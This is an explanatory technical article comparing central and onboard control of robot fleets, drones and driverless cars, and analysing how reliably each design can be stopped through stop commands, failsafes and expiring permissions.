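# Central control and onboard autonomy in robot fleets, and what each means for shutdown

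## Where a fleet's decisions are made and what it means to stop it

A robot fleet is a set of physical machines, such as warehouse robots, driverless cars, drones or boats, that one operator runs for one purpose. Central servers, the computer on each machine, or both can decide how the machines move. Amazon's warehouse robots are near the centralized end of this range. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes mobile robots that carry shelves and parcels between marked locations on the floor, following tasks "issued by a centralized coordinator". Some of the small explosive drones that the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) used to attack Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 operated at the other end after losing their radio signal in flight. According to an SBU statement in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, those drones continued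 along a preplanned route and their warheads went off automatically at the target.

Amazon can halt a warehouse floor through its coordinator, but nobody could have recalled the drones once the radio link was dead. Most fleets fall between these two cases, and where they fall depends largely on how quickly each decision must be made.

### What a moving machine has to decide

| Decision | How soon the next answer is due | Usual place |
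|---|---|---|
| Balance and motor control | 1 to 5 milliseconds | Onboard |
| Collision avoidance | 50 milliseconds to half a second | Onboard |
| Route | Seconds to minutes | Onboard or on a server |
| Task | Minutes to hours | On a server, or with a person |
| Goal or target | Hours to days | Usually with a person |

These times are approximate and come mainly from a layered design for army ground vehicles, which Albus set out in 2002 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. The lowest layer sends new commands to the motors every 5 milliseconds. The next adjusts steering and speed every 50 milliseconds, and the third recomputes an obstacle-free path every half second, looking 5 seconds ahead (50 metres, at 10 metres per second). Plans for the whole vehicle reach about a minute ahead, and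 plans for groups of vehicles reach from ten minutes to a day ahead. Each layer plans roughly ten times further ahead than the one below, in less detail. The army's test vehicles used only the three lowest layers more or less in full, but they regularly crossed more than a kilometre of rough ground without human help.

Much newer machines have the same layers of control. The humanoid robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has one neural network that adjusts its balance 1,000 times a second, another that sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and a slower one that interprets the scene and works out what to do next.

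Any remote computer is too far away to handle the top rows of the table. The driverless taxi company Waymo, in *Advice, not control* (2026), reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its US staff. A question and its answer therefore spend about 300 milliseconds in transit, not counting the time anyone needs to think. In that time, Albus's lowest layer would send 60 motor commands, and a car moving at, say, 15 metres per second would travel 4.5 metres.

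Irregular delay is arguably a worse problem than long delay. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, write the requirement as a probability:

P(τ ≤ T) ≥ 1 − ε

Here τ is the whole delay, from sensing through upload, queueing and computation to the returning command. T is the deadline for the decision, and ε is the share of late answers that the designer will tolerate. Suppose one answer in a thousand comes late. A motor loop that needs an answer every 5 milliseconds then gets a late one every five seconds on average. A route planner that needs one every 5 seconds gets a late one about every 83 minutes, and in the meantime the vehicle can probably keep to its old route. In practice, the motor loop would have a larger share of late answers than the route planner, because a 5-millisecond deadline is much harder to meet. Ali and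 colleagues therefore keep stabilisation, collision avoidance and emergency stops on or near the machine, and assign fleet coordination and long-range planning to more distant computers.

Advocates of central control also keep the fastest decisions onboard. *Who will control the swarm?* (Myers, 2017) describes a Stanford laboratory whose director, John Ousterhout, expected data centres to run self-driving cars and drones collectively, because pooled data gives a wider view than any single machine has. The laboratory still left stability and near-term collision avoidance on the device because it held that they need a response within a millisecond. That limit looks too strict for collision avoidance, since a vehicle at 10 metres per second moves one centimetre in a millisecond.

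### Four ways to divide the decisions

With balance and motor control fixed onboard, designers can distribute the remaining decisions in four main ways.

Under remote piloting, a distant person steers the machine moment by moment. The Ukrainian drones were flown this way for at least part of their flight. The SBU's head told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that the operators gathered at one control point and that each was assigned a specific aircraft as a target. An SBU source told Kyiv Post that the operators flew the drones in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Janes, however, thinks it likely that pilots took manual control only near the targets, because the control software could send data over mobile-phone networks and could also fly a drone between programmed waypoints. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says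 the autopilot also kept drones on course when pilots temporarily lost the signal.

In a server-planned fleet, central software assigns tasks and manages traffic, while each machine executes short moves. Amazon's robots perform only a few actions: driving forward, turning, loading or unloading, and waiting. The difficulty is that hundreds of robots on one floor get in each other's way, causing jams and deadlocks unless the planner predicts them. Amazon had deployed a million robots by 2025, according to GeekWire's *Amazon’s robot workforce hits 1 million*. Amazon likens its DeepFleet software to a traffic management system for a congested city.

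Waymo's taxis use a third arrangement, onboard driving with remote assistance. The car's own software drives, and in a confusing situation it sends a question to a person, whose advice it can use or reject. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is too few to drive them all. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, says its staff can also advise a truck but have no means of driving it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company responses to RAO letter* ("RAO" stands for remote assistance operator).

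There is disagreement about how much of the driving these assistants do. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that software can be "in charge" of driving without doing all of it. A case in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on a 2026 inquiry into seven companies, gives this objection some support. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from an assistant that it was free to reject. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Tesla told the inquiry that its staff can also take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, so one fleet can switch between assistance and piloting.

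A swarm has no fixed centre. Its machines settle their spacing and movements by exchanging messages. The US Department of Defense demonstrated one in October 2016, when three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California and the drones arranged themselves into formations. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* uses the word more loosely, for any three or more unmanned machines under one command, even if a single station directs them all. The narrower meaning is more useful for questions of shutdown, because a group without a centre has no single computer that an operator can switch off to halt it. A stop order has to reach every machine, directly or through its neighbours.

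### Three levels of stopping

"Stop" is also ambiguous. It can mean ending the machine's task, so that a delivery drone abandons its delivery but stays in the air. It can mean putting the machine in a safe state, the condition in which it does least harm once its task is over. For a driverless car, this often means being parked off the road. Or it can mean turning the power off, so that the motors cannot move anything.

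Cutting power is the most final of these, and doing it too early can be disastrous. ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot that flew the Ukrainian drones, therefore checks whether the aircraft has landed. If a multi-rotor drone loses its pilot's signal after landing, it shuts off its motors immediately, but in flight it can land or fly home first, according to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*. The manual also warns that on certain helicopters a badly configured receiver will shut down the motor when the signal is lost, "and the helicopter will crash".

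Factory engineers have standard terms for some of what stopping a machine can mean. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

- Category 0 removes power at once. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes this as an "uncontrolled" stop, which means only that the motors have no power left to brake with. A lightly loaded conveyor belt is a suitable machine for it, since friction soon halts the belt.
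- Category 1 brakes under power and then removes it. The manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, makes this the default: the motors bring the robot arm to rest, and the controller cuts their power after about one second.
- Category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes an arm that halts without leaving its planned path and keeps its motors powered afterwards.

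*Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, accepts categories 0 and 1 for emergency shutdown and rules out category 2, presumably because category 2 leaves the motors powered, and a powered motor can still move if a fault or a wrong command reaches it. All three categories suit machines supported by the floor. The nearest equivalent for a drone is a category 1 stop that takes minutes, in which the drone lands under power before switching off.

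### Missed stops and unwanted stops

A missed stop is a machine's failure to stop when it was meant to, and an unwanted stop is one that nobody intended. Either can happen when a machine receives no radio signal.

ArduPilot lists several reasons an autopilot may lose its pilot's signal, including a transmitter that was switched off, a drone that flew out of range and a broken wire. The autopilot waits for a set time and then reacts the same way to all of them, so a loose wire can end a flight that the pilot wanted to continue. Some cheap receivers respond to a lost signal by repeating the last stick positions they received, so the autopilot cannot detect the loss and the drone flies on with nobody in control. Unwanted stops can happen on a larger scale with driverless cars. Several of the companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey design their cars to pull over when they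 cannot reach a remote assistant in time, so a network fault can park cars that have nothing wrong with them.

Making a machine wait longer before it stops after losing its radio link tends to reduce unwanted stops but delay necessary ones. Suppose links across a fleet drop out for more than one second 200 times a day, and for more than ten seconds 5 times a day. A one-second limit causes 200 unwanted stops a day, while a ten-second limit causes 5. But if an operator really has lost control of a machine moving at 10 metres per second, the longer limit lets it travel 100 metres before it reacts, instead of 10.

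Adding a second stop channel can reduce either missed stops or unwanted stops, but it increases the other. Suppose that each of two independent channels fails to deliver 1% of real stop orders and, over some period, has a 1% chance of producing a false one. If either channel alone can stop the machine, missed stops fall to 0.01% and unwanted stops rise to about 2%. If both channels must agree, missed stops rise to about 2% and unwanted stops fall to 0.01%. With three channels and a rule that any two suffice, both errors fall to about 0.03%. This result assumes that the channels fail independently, which would not be true if a jammer blocked all three radio links at once.

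Operators also reasonably disagree about whether it is worse for a robot to stop unnecessarily or to fail to stop. A taxi that parks for no reason blocks a lane. An unwanted stop in the Ukrainian strike would have wasted a drone, so the planners programmed the drones to carry on.

### Deciding and permitting

The power to decide what a machine does next is separate from the power to permit it to keep operating, so whoever steers a machine can't necessarily stop it.

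The power to stop a fleet can be separate from the power to steer it, as the drone delivery company Zipline shows. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), Zipline's aircraft automatically follow routes that staff program before the flight, and one remote pilot may oversee up to six aircraft. The agency does not steer the aircraft, but it can cancel the waiver at any time, and the waiver lapses on 30 September 2028 unless the agency renews it.

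The FAA's power is legal, however, so a cancellation notice grounds no aircraft until someone at Zipline reads it and acts. Engineers can build a similar condition into the machine itself, so that it stops unless the operator keeps renewing an expiring permission. A drone built this way could make all its own flying decisions and still come down when the renewals stopped. A warehouse robot without such a condition could finish a route it had already received in full, even after the server that planned the route had failed.

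## How central and onboard control run a fleet

A central system can clear each robot to travel only as far as a particular square, rather than giving it a whole route. The British online grocer Ocado does this at its warehouse in Erith, London. Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article that quotes Paul Clarke, then Ocado's technology chief, describes two grids of rails there, each the size of three football pitches and with over 1,700 robots. The robots drive over stacks of bins up to 21 deep, lift out the bins that hold a customer's groceries, and bring them to people who pack the order.

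### One cycle of central control

Each cycle begins with the robots reporting their position and state. Amazon's paper *DeepFleet* describes a robot by where it is, which way it faces, where it is going and whether it is carrying anything. The server combines these reports into a picture of the whole floor.

The server then plans for all the robots at once. MIT News' *AI system keeps warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a system in which a neural network first decides which robots should have priority, and a conventional planning algorithm then works out how each one gets from point to point. Ocado's planner also chooses where to put bins down, so that those holding items customers will probably order next are within easy reach. When Ingenia's article appeared, Ocado was introducing control software that could make three million routing calculations a second.

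Commands go out by radio. An Ocado robot receives clearance to drive to a square, and when it leaves a square, it reports that the square is free for another robot. This confirmation also prevents crashes. A robot that breaks down never reports leaving, so its square stays closed to the others.

Ocado's system contacts each robot ten times a second, or at least 17,000 contacts a second on one grid. The robots have a top speed of about 9 miles per hour, or 4 metres per second (Knutsson, 2025, *AI-powered robot army that packs your groceries in minutes*), so a robot can travel about 40 centimetres between contacts. Robots pass each other with less than 10 millimetres to spare.

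Ordinary Wi-Fi would be poorly suited to this. A moving robot has to switch from one access point to the next, which in practice takes around 300 milliseconds at best, according to an account of warehouse network design in Manufacturing AUTOMATION. An Ocado robot at full speed would miss three contacts and travel 1.2 metres in that time. Ocado therefore built its own network from mobile-phone technology and reserved a slice of time and radio frequency for each robot. SupplyChainBrain's *Online Grocer Ocado Uses 4G to Communicate With Warehouse Bots* (2016) reports that an early version served more than 1,000 robots within a radius of 150 metres.

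Ocado's clearances work like an expiring permission, but they run out with distance instead of time. If the server stops transmitting, a robot should go no further than the last square it had clearance for. How far the fleet keeps moving therefore depends on how much track the server had already cleared.

Clarke told Ingenia that Ocado could not process enough orders if its robots were autonomous and "moving around the grid dodging one another". He had helped design the central system, and Ingenia cites no trial of the alternative, but his argument is plausible for a grid this crowded. One robot's shortest route can block ten others, and only a planner with every robot's destination can predict this.

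Amazon is trying to predict robot traffic further ahead with its DeepFleet models. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, says they already make the fleet 10% more efficient. The best traffic predictions came from models that did not take in the whole floor. One that considered only the 30 nearest robots, along with nearby objects and floor markers, predicted a minute of movement with an average position error of 8.7 metres, after correcting for differences in timing. A model nine times larger, which treated the entire floor as an image, was off by 25 metres. Amazon trained the two models on different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a central planner may not need to consider how every robot affects every other.

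### Robots whose model runs in a data centre

Central control software can run outside the building. Ocado used to run its control software on computers at each warehouse, and a LeadDev talk (2023) covers its move to the cloud. Developers can also use the cloud to run the AI model that interprets a single robot's camera images. The cloud appeals to them because it offers more computing power. *To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018) compares running small drones' software onboard with running it on a cluster of ten servers. Tasks generally finished sooner on the servers because the drones had weak processors, but route-following and obstacle avoidance took almost the same time in both places.

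The drawback of central control is that the robot acts on old information. Suppose a camera image takes 50 milliseconds to reach the data centre, the model needs 100 milliseconds to choose a movement, and the answer takes 50 milliseconds to come back. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in that time. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) points out that a faster data connection does not necessarily help, because the link may have plenty of capacity while the information is still "stale on arrival" for a drone that has to correct for a gust of wind.

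A designer can keep the robot moving smoothly while it waits for the model's next answer by having the model send a batch of movements instead of one. In the same illustration, if a batch lasted one second, its last movement would be based on an image 1.2 seconds old, and the robot would have travelled 2.4 metres since taking it. If somebody switched off the data centre just after a batch arrived, the robot would still carry out the second of movements stored in its memory unless something onboard intervened.

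### One cycle of onboard control

A machine that decides for itself repeatedly senses its surroundings, estimates where it and other objects are, plans a movement and acts on the plan. Schildbach (2025), in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, develops a version of this process in which robots avoid each other without exchanging messages. Like drivers on a road, they all follow rules that their designers fixed in advance.

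In each cycle, a robot measures its own position and velocity and those of every other robot. It then calculates how each of them, itself included, would come to rest by braking in a straight line. The number of cycles this takes is

n = ⌈v / (a × Δt)⌉

where v is the robot's speed, a is the hardest braking it can manage, Δt is the length of one cycle, and the brackets mean rounding up. A robot moving at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared, with ten cycles a second, would need 20 cycles, or two seconds, and would cover 4 metres.

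The robot next calculates a flat virtual wall halfway between its own braking path and each neighbour's, for every moment along the two paths. It may choose any movement that makes progress towards its goal and still leaves it able to brake without touching a wall. Its neighbours calculate the same walls from the same measurements and stay on their own sides. The robot plans several movements ahead but carries out only the first, then measures again and replans.

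Schildbach proves that robots following this method never collide and never run out of safe moves. The proof makes strong assumptions: all robots are identical, their clocks agree, nothing disturbs their motion, and every robot measures all the others perfectly. The last assumption removes the estimating step, which is hard in practice because cameras and other sensors are noisy and objects block each other from view.

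Usefully, every robot in this design always has a workable plan for stopping. But if the fleet used no radio, an operator could not trigger that plan without a separate channel for stop commands.

### How neighbours reach agreement

Avoiding collisions requires no joint decision, but choosing a common altitude or direction does. A swarm can make such choices by averaging. Each machine sends its current value to its neighbours and moves part of the way towards the values it receives:

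new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the machine's own value, the sum runs over its neighbours' values xⱼ, and ε sets how far that value moves in each round. Suppose four drones fly in a line, and each can receive messages only from the drones next to it. Three start with a proposed altitude of 40 metres and the last starts with 80. With ε at one quarter, the values after one round are 40, 40, 50 and 70, and after two rounds they are 40, 42.5, 52.5 and 65. The first drone's value stays the same until the third round because changes spread only one drone per round. After 18 rounds all four are within a metre of the average, 50. A line of 40 drones would need roughly a hundred times as many rounds.

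Drones can pass on an order much faster than they can negotiate. If each drone just repeated a stop command to the next, the command would reach the last of the four drones in line after three hops.

Real messages also get lost. Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone swarms*, explains that drones in a swarm often broadcast without waiting for a reply, which keeps delays short and works well at close range. But a drone then gets no acknowledgement and has to infer from its neighbours' behaviour whether they received its message. This would be awkward for a stop command, since the sender could not tell which drones had missed it until it saw them still flying.

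### Hybrid and switching designs

Some designs fall between a single planner and a group of equals because the robots choose a temporary leader. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes one developed by Marco Dorigo's group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Every robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one. When two groups meet, one can recruit the other, and the recruited group's leader gives up its position. Repeated mergers produce a tree with a single brain at the top. Sensor readings travel up the tree and instructions travel down, but each robot communicates only with the robots directly above and below it. A robot can still steer around a small obstacle on its own.

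Robots can also change leaders during a mission. In one experiment, a group had to get through a wall with two openings. The robots that detected an opening voted according to its size, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. If a brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place and continues with the same goals.

Zhu and colleagues tested the design on five missions, including search and rescue, with up to 12 real robots and up to 75 simulated ones. The robots completed the missions in every trial. The researchers also simulated up to 250 robots and presented this as evidence that the design scales. But in ASME's *The Best of Both Worlds for Robotic Swarms*, Dorigo said the current version is fully reliable up to 125 robots and somewhat stable up to 220, and that performance "degrades substantially" beyond that.

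A group can also choose a leader too early. *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (2024) studies a swarm whose degree of centralisation can be adjusted in an environmental monitoring task. Swarms that centralised before they had gathered enough information tended to get stuck on a poor solution.

Zhou and Hunt start from the opposite end, with a fleet that normally has a central planner and falls back on local rules under stress. The stress might be an overloaded planner, a wall that blocks the radio, or an enemy who could locate the fleet by its transmissions. Their rule compares two costs:

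switch to local control when C > L + h

C is the cost of central control, including penalties for current problems, L is the cost of local control, and h is a margin that keeps the fleet from switching back and forth. If L were 10 and h were 3, for example, a fleet would stay under central control when C is 12 and switch to local control when C reaches 14. The rule applies separately to each part of the fleet, so one congested corner of a warehouse could switch while the rest stays under central control.

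Zhou and Hunt simulated an overloaded planner but not a failing radio link. As the number of robots grew, the system moved from an optimal planner to a faster approximate one, and then to local rules once the approximate planner was finishing fewer than half its batches in time. When workloads changed, it switched modes without flipping rapidly back and forth. The simulation modeled running times and costs but not the robots' movement.

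A failing link would be harder to handle than an overloaded planner, because in Zhou and Hunt's scheme the central planner orders every switch to local control, and it can't send that order if its link suddenly goes dead. Each robot would need its own test for a lost link, such as a count of missed messages. Robots might then switch at different moments, and Zhou and Hunt acknowledge a "window of vulnerability" in which some follow the planner while others follow local rules. They also propose that robots reject orders from a planner that seems compromised. That could protect a fleet against a hijacker, but a robot might also mistake a genuine but unexpected stop command for an attack.

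Federated designs leave even more authority with the individual robot. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that ask each other for services, such as opening a secured door, and can accept, postpone, negotiate or refuse the requests they receive. A human can withdraw one robot's authority to make requests of another, but the withdrawal takes effect only at the next request and does not interrupt a task already under way. An operator who withdrew that authority while a robot was opening the door would need another way to keep the door shut.

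### Experiments that compare the designs

*Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues, 2024) compared five control structures on the same task, in which simulated ground robots had to visit all 256 cells of a 4-by-4-metre arena scattered with small obstacles. In four of the five structures, drones overhead helped them. The researchers ran 50 trials of each structure in each setting, 2,000 in all. The table gives the averages for eight ground robots among 100 obstacles, first with all eight working and then with four breaking down early in the run.

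| Control structure | Cells visited | Time steps | Cells visited, four robots failed | Time steps, four robots failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, no drones | 93.5% | 7,624 | 82.0% | 9,275 |
| Random walk, drones send robots away from crowded areas | 92.4% | 7,612 | 80.5% | 8,901 |
| Self-organising hierarchy with three drones | 100% | 4,101 | 61.7% | 4,101 |
| One drone leads all robots in a line | 100% | 4,101 | 61.7% | 4,101 |
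| One drone directs robots along routes planned in advance | 100% | 3,392 | 58.6% | 3,360 |

With every robot working, the more centralised structures covered the whole arena in about half the time. After breakdowns, they had still generally covered as much ground as the random walks, or more, when Jamshidpey and colleagues compared them over equal amounts of time. The overall results after breakdowns seem to favour the random walks, but those robots kept going for more than twice as long. The centralised structures were also held back because the experiment did not allow the supervising drones to change their sweep to make up for lost robots.

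The hierarchy performed almost exactly like the single leader, which is encouraging for Dorigo's group, where several of these researchers work. However, no supervising drone failed in these trials. Ground robots in the hierarchy fall back on a random walk if they lose contact with their supervisors, so their performance would presumably drop towards the first row of the table until a new leader took over. The experiment was also small, with at most 16 ground robots, and Jamshidpey and colleagues note that a single supervisor might become a bottleneck with, say, 500.

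Hu and colleagues looked for that bottleneck in 2018, using 12 real drones and a simulator they had checked against the real drones. Their central controller compared all the drones and gave each task to the most suitable one. In the distributed version, each drone took the first task on the list that its sensors and battery could handle. With 12 drones, both versions assigned tasks about equally fast, and the central controller made better choices. With 1,000 simulated drones, the central controller sometimes took longer to assign a task than the drone took to perform it, while the distributed version hardly slowed down. At 10,000 drones, most tasks waited a long time for the central controller to assign them.

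Central control was more reliable, however. When the researchers repeatedly cut off a random tenth of the drones, tasks under distributed control took 56% longer on average than under central control, and 18% never finished. The central controller could detect when a drone became unreachable and give its task to another, which the distributed version did not do.

The speed results, at least, are now mostly of historical interest. The central controller spent about a third of its time exchanging messages, and most of the rest checking the drones and assigning tasks one after another. Hu and colleagues estimated that faster networking and several schedulers working in parallel would make central control viable for large fleets. Ocado's 1,700 robots per grid suggest that they were right, although warehouse robots on rails are easier to manage than drones. The distributed version was not a swarm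 in the usual sense, because its drones never exchanged messages. They took their tasks from a list in the cloud, so they too depended on a centre.

### Predictability against fault tolerance

Vásárhelyi, a physicist at Eötvös University in Budapest, makes the broader case for central control in Europhysics News. He spent many years building decentralised swarms, and he writes that his team once "blindly believed" such swarms were the only future. The company the team founded in 2015 never really found customers for large autonomous swarms, but it did find them for drone shows, which run on central control.

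He first argues that central control is predictable. When one planner sets every path, the drones do the same thing each time, so engineers can test a flight in advance and aviation authorities can certify it more easily. A supervisor can notice when a drone leaves its path, and investigators can trace a mistake to the order that caused it. The drones can also be simpler and cheaper because they don't need to negotiate with each other. In a swarm, by contrast, the operator sets the task and perhaps the area and preferred speed, and the drones work out the rest among themselves, so nobody can predict exactly where each one will fly.

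Vásárhelyi heads the drone-show company, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it contradicts his earlier views. Drone shows also suit central control, because the choreography is settled in advance and a ground station is nearby. He would still leave last-minute collision avoidance and other quick local decisions to the drones.

A predictable robot is also not always easy to stop. Vásárhelyi counts a drone flight as centrally controlled if a ground station planned it before take-off, even if nobody changes the plan afterwards. Such a drone could keep flying without its ground station, just as a warehouse robot could keep moving once it has received its full route.

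Swarm researchers had answered much of this before he wrote it. Zhu and colleagues accept that central systems are easier to design and that swarms have been slow to leave the laboratory, but they object that a strictly central system always has a bottleneck and a single point of failure. The bottleneck objection looks weaker than it used to. Vásárhelyi reports that central systems already control several thousand real drones, whereas Dorigo's hierarchy becomes unreliable at a few hundred simulated robots. Simpler swarms have been scaled further, and Vásárhelyi's own team simulated 5,000 decentralised drones but flew at most 100 outdoors.

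The point about failure is stronger, but neither experiment tested it. Jamshidpey and colleagues disabled ground robots, and Hu and colleagues disconnected drones. Central control did well in both because the planner still worked and could compensate for the lost machines. Only a design like Dorigo's can cope with losing the planner itself.

A swarm that can replace a broken leader is harder to shut down, because it will also replace a leader that an operator has switched off, and the new leader will continue the mission.

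## Stop commands and permissions that expire

A machine that receives no usable messages can't tell whether its radio has broken, somebody is jamming the link, or the operator has switched off the central computer. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the engineering company Siemens on a humanoid robot that carried small cubes around a work cell. The researchers cut the robot's connection to its safety controller in four ways: turning off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a network cable, and stopping the controller itself. They tried each method three times, and every time the robot's software reacted to the missing messages by bringing it to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

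A designer therefore has to choose the same response to a lost signal, whatever the cause. If the machines stop, anyone with a jammer can halt the fleet. If they carry on, a jammer, a hill or a flat battery in the transmitter can keep a stop command from reaching them.

Better receivers solve only part of this problem. A receiver can often detect jamming, because a jammer raises the noise on the channel, but detecting it doesn't show whether the operator is trying to stop the machine. The central computer could also send a warning before it shuts down, but the warning might not arrive either.

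Some machines keep going after they lose contact, although nobody chose that response. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two robotic rubbish bins that hidden researchers drove around plazas in New York by remote control. In early tests, a robot that went out of range just before receiving a stop command could keep driving, because the circuit board that ran its motors held the last command it had received. The researchers could not then stop it from their computers.

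### Stopping 1,000 machines by command

Suppose an operator broadcasts a stop command to 1,000 machines, and each has a 99% chance of receiving it. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.) On average, ten machines miss the command. The chance that all of them receive it is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000.

Repeating the command helps a great deal if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. After two broadcasts, a given machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having missed both, and the chance that all 1,000 have received at least one is 90%. After three broadcasts, the chance that all have received at least one is 99.9%. But radio failures often have a lasting cause. If ten of the machines have broken receivers or are in a basement, repeating the broadcast won't reach them.

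The operator could ask each machine to confirm that it has stopped. If confirmations also get through 99% of the time, about 980 of them arrive. Of the 20 machines the operator doesn't hear from, about ten never received the command and are still moving, while the other ten have stopped but their confirmations were lost. The operator can't tell the two groups apart. Having the operator acknowledge each confirmation doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the last message in the exchange can also be lost.

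### Paying for certainty with unwanted stops

With expiring permissions, the operator stops the fleet by no longer sending renewals, and a jammer can't block a message that nobody sends.

The drawback is that lost renewals cause unwanted stops. Suppose the central computer sends each of 1,000 machines a renewal every second, 1% of renewals are lost independently, and a machine stops after missing three in a row. The chance of losing any particular three renewals is 0.01³, or one in a million. The computer sends 3.6 million renewals an hour, so the fleet has about 3.6 unwanted stops an hour. If machines stop only after missing five in a row, the chance falls to one in ten billion, and the fleet has an unwanted stop about once every 2,800 hours, or nearly four months.

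At 15 metres per second, a machine covers 45 metres before it reacts to three missed renewals and 75 metres before it reacts to five. Braking adds to both distances.

On these figures, two extra seconds seem worth accepting, and more frequent renewals seem even better. With ten renewals a second, a machine could wait for five missed renewals and still react in half a second, after travelling 7.5 metres. The fleet would have an unwanted stop about once in 280 hours.

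### Real outages come in bursts

Both calculations assume that losses are independent, but on real radio links they usually aren't. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a paper on remote robotic surgery, explains that severe losses on wireless networks tend to come in bursts. On mobile-phone networks, a burst can last for hundreds of milliseconds, for example when the signal fades or the device switches to another base station. A half-second burst would block all five renewals in the faster scheme.

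Much longer interruptions also happen. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) tracked the delay of camera images sent from a car during a drive of about seven and a half minutes. The delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds and could stay high for more than 30 seconds. The spikes tended to occur where the car switched base stations. Renewals might be delayed less, since they are tiny compared with camera images and travel to the car rather than from it. But if base-station switches interrupt renewals, cars in a fleet would tend to stop at the same few places, perhaps one behind another.

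The surgery paper models the length of a burst with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which long outages are rare but not nearly as rare as independent losses would make them. Under this distribution, the chance that an outage lasts longer than t is

P(outage > t) = (1 + t/λ)^(−α)

where λ sets the typical length and α sets how quickly long outages become rare. Take λ as one second and α as 2, so that the average outage lasts one second. If each link is still down 1% of the time, each machine has 36 outages an hour and the whole fleet has 36,000. The table compares the two kinds of loss.

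| Time limit | Unwanted stops an hour, independent losses | Unwanted stops an hour, losses in bursts | Distance before reacting, at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 3.6 | 2,250 | 45 m |
| 5 seconds | 0.00036 | 1,000 | 75 m |
| 10 seconds | practically none | 300 | 150 m |
| 30 seconds | practically none | 37 | 450 m |

Raising the limit from three seconds to five makes unwanted stops 10,000 times rarer if losses are independent, but only about halves them if losses come in these bursts. Sending renewals more often doesn't help against bursts, because a machine misses every renewal sent during an outage.

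The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to the right time limit. A designer should measure how long outages last in the places where the fleet will work, and then choose the limit T from

unwanted stops per hour = outages per hour × P(outage > T)

With outages as bad as those in the table, no time limit on permissions gives both few unwanted stops and a short stopping distance. An operator can largely avoid this trade-off by using both stop commands and expiring permissions. A stop command halts the machines that are in contact almost at once, and the rest stop when their permissions expire, after, say, 30 seconds. A jammer could block the stop command, but this would delay the stop only until the permissions ran out.

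### Leases and the time to wait

The idea of an expiring permission comes from computing. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) considers workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation can safely use its copy only if nobody has changed the original. The server therefore grants it a lease, which gives the holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". While the lease lasts, the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. In the paper's example, the wait is at most 10 seconds.

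Gray and Cheriton proposed a simpler method for files that almost every workstation uses, such as standard programs. The server regularly broadcasts a renewal of all the leases on these files. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases on it to expire. It doesn't have to contact any workstation or keep a list of which ones hold a lease.

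An operator can stop a fleet in the same way, and can calculate how long to wait. Suppose each permission states the time at which it expires. Then every machine must have stopped within

W = L + ε + b

of the moment when the central computer issued its last renewal. L is the length of the permission, ε is the furthest that any machine's clock may be behind the central one, and b is the longest time that any machine needs to come to rest. With a permission of 5 seconds, clocks that agree to within 0.1 seconds, and cars that brake from 15 metres per second in 3 seconds, W is 8.1 seconds. By then all 20 of the silent machines in the earlier example would have stopped, and none of them would have had to confirm it.

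The clock allowance matters because some clock errors are dangerous. If a machine's clock runs slow, or the central clock runs fast, the operator may conclude that a permission has expired while the machine is still relying on it. Gray and Cheriton note that the opposite errors only create extra traffic in a file system. In a fleet, they would cause unwanted stops.

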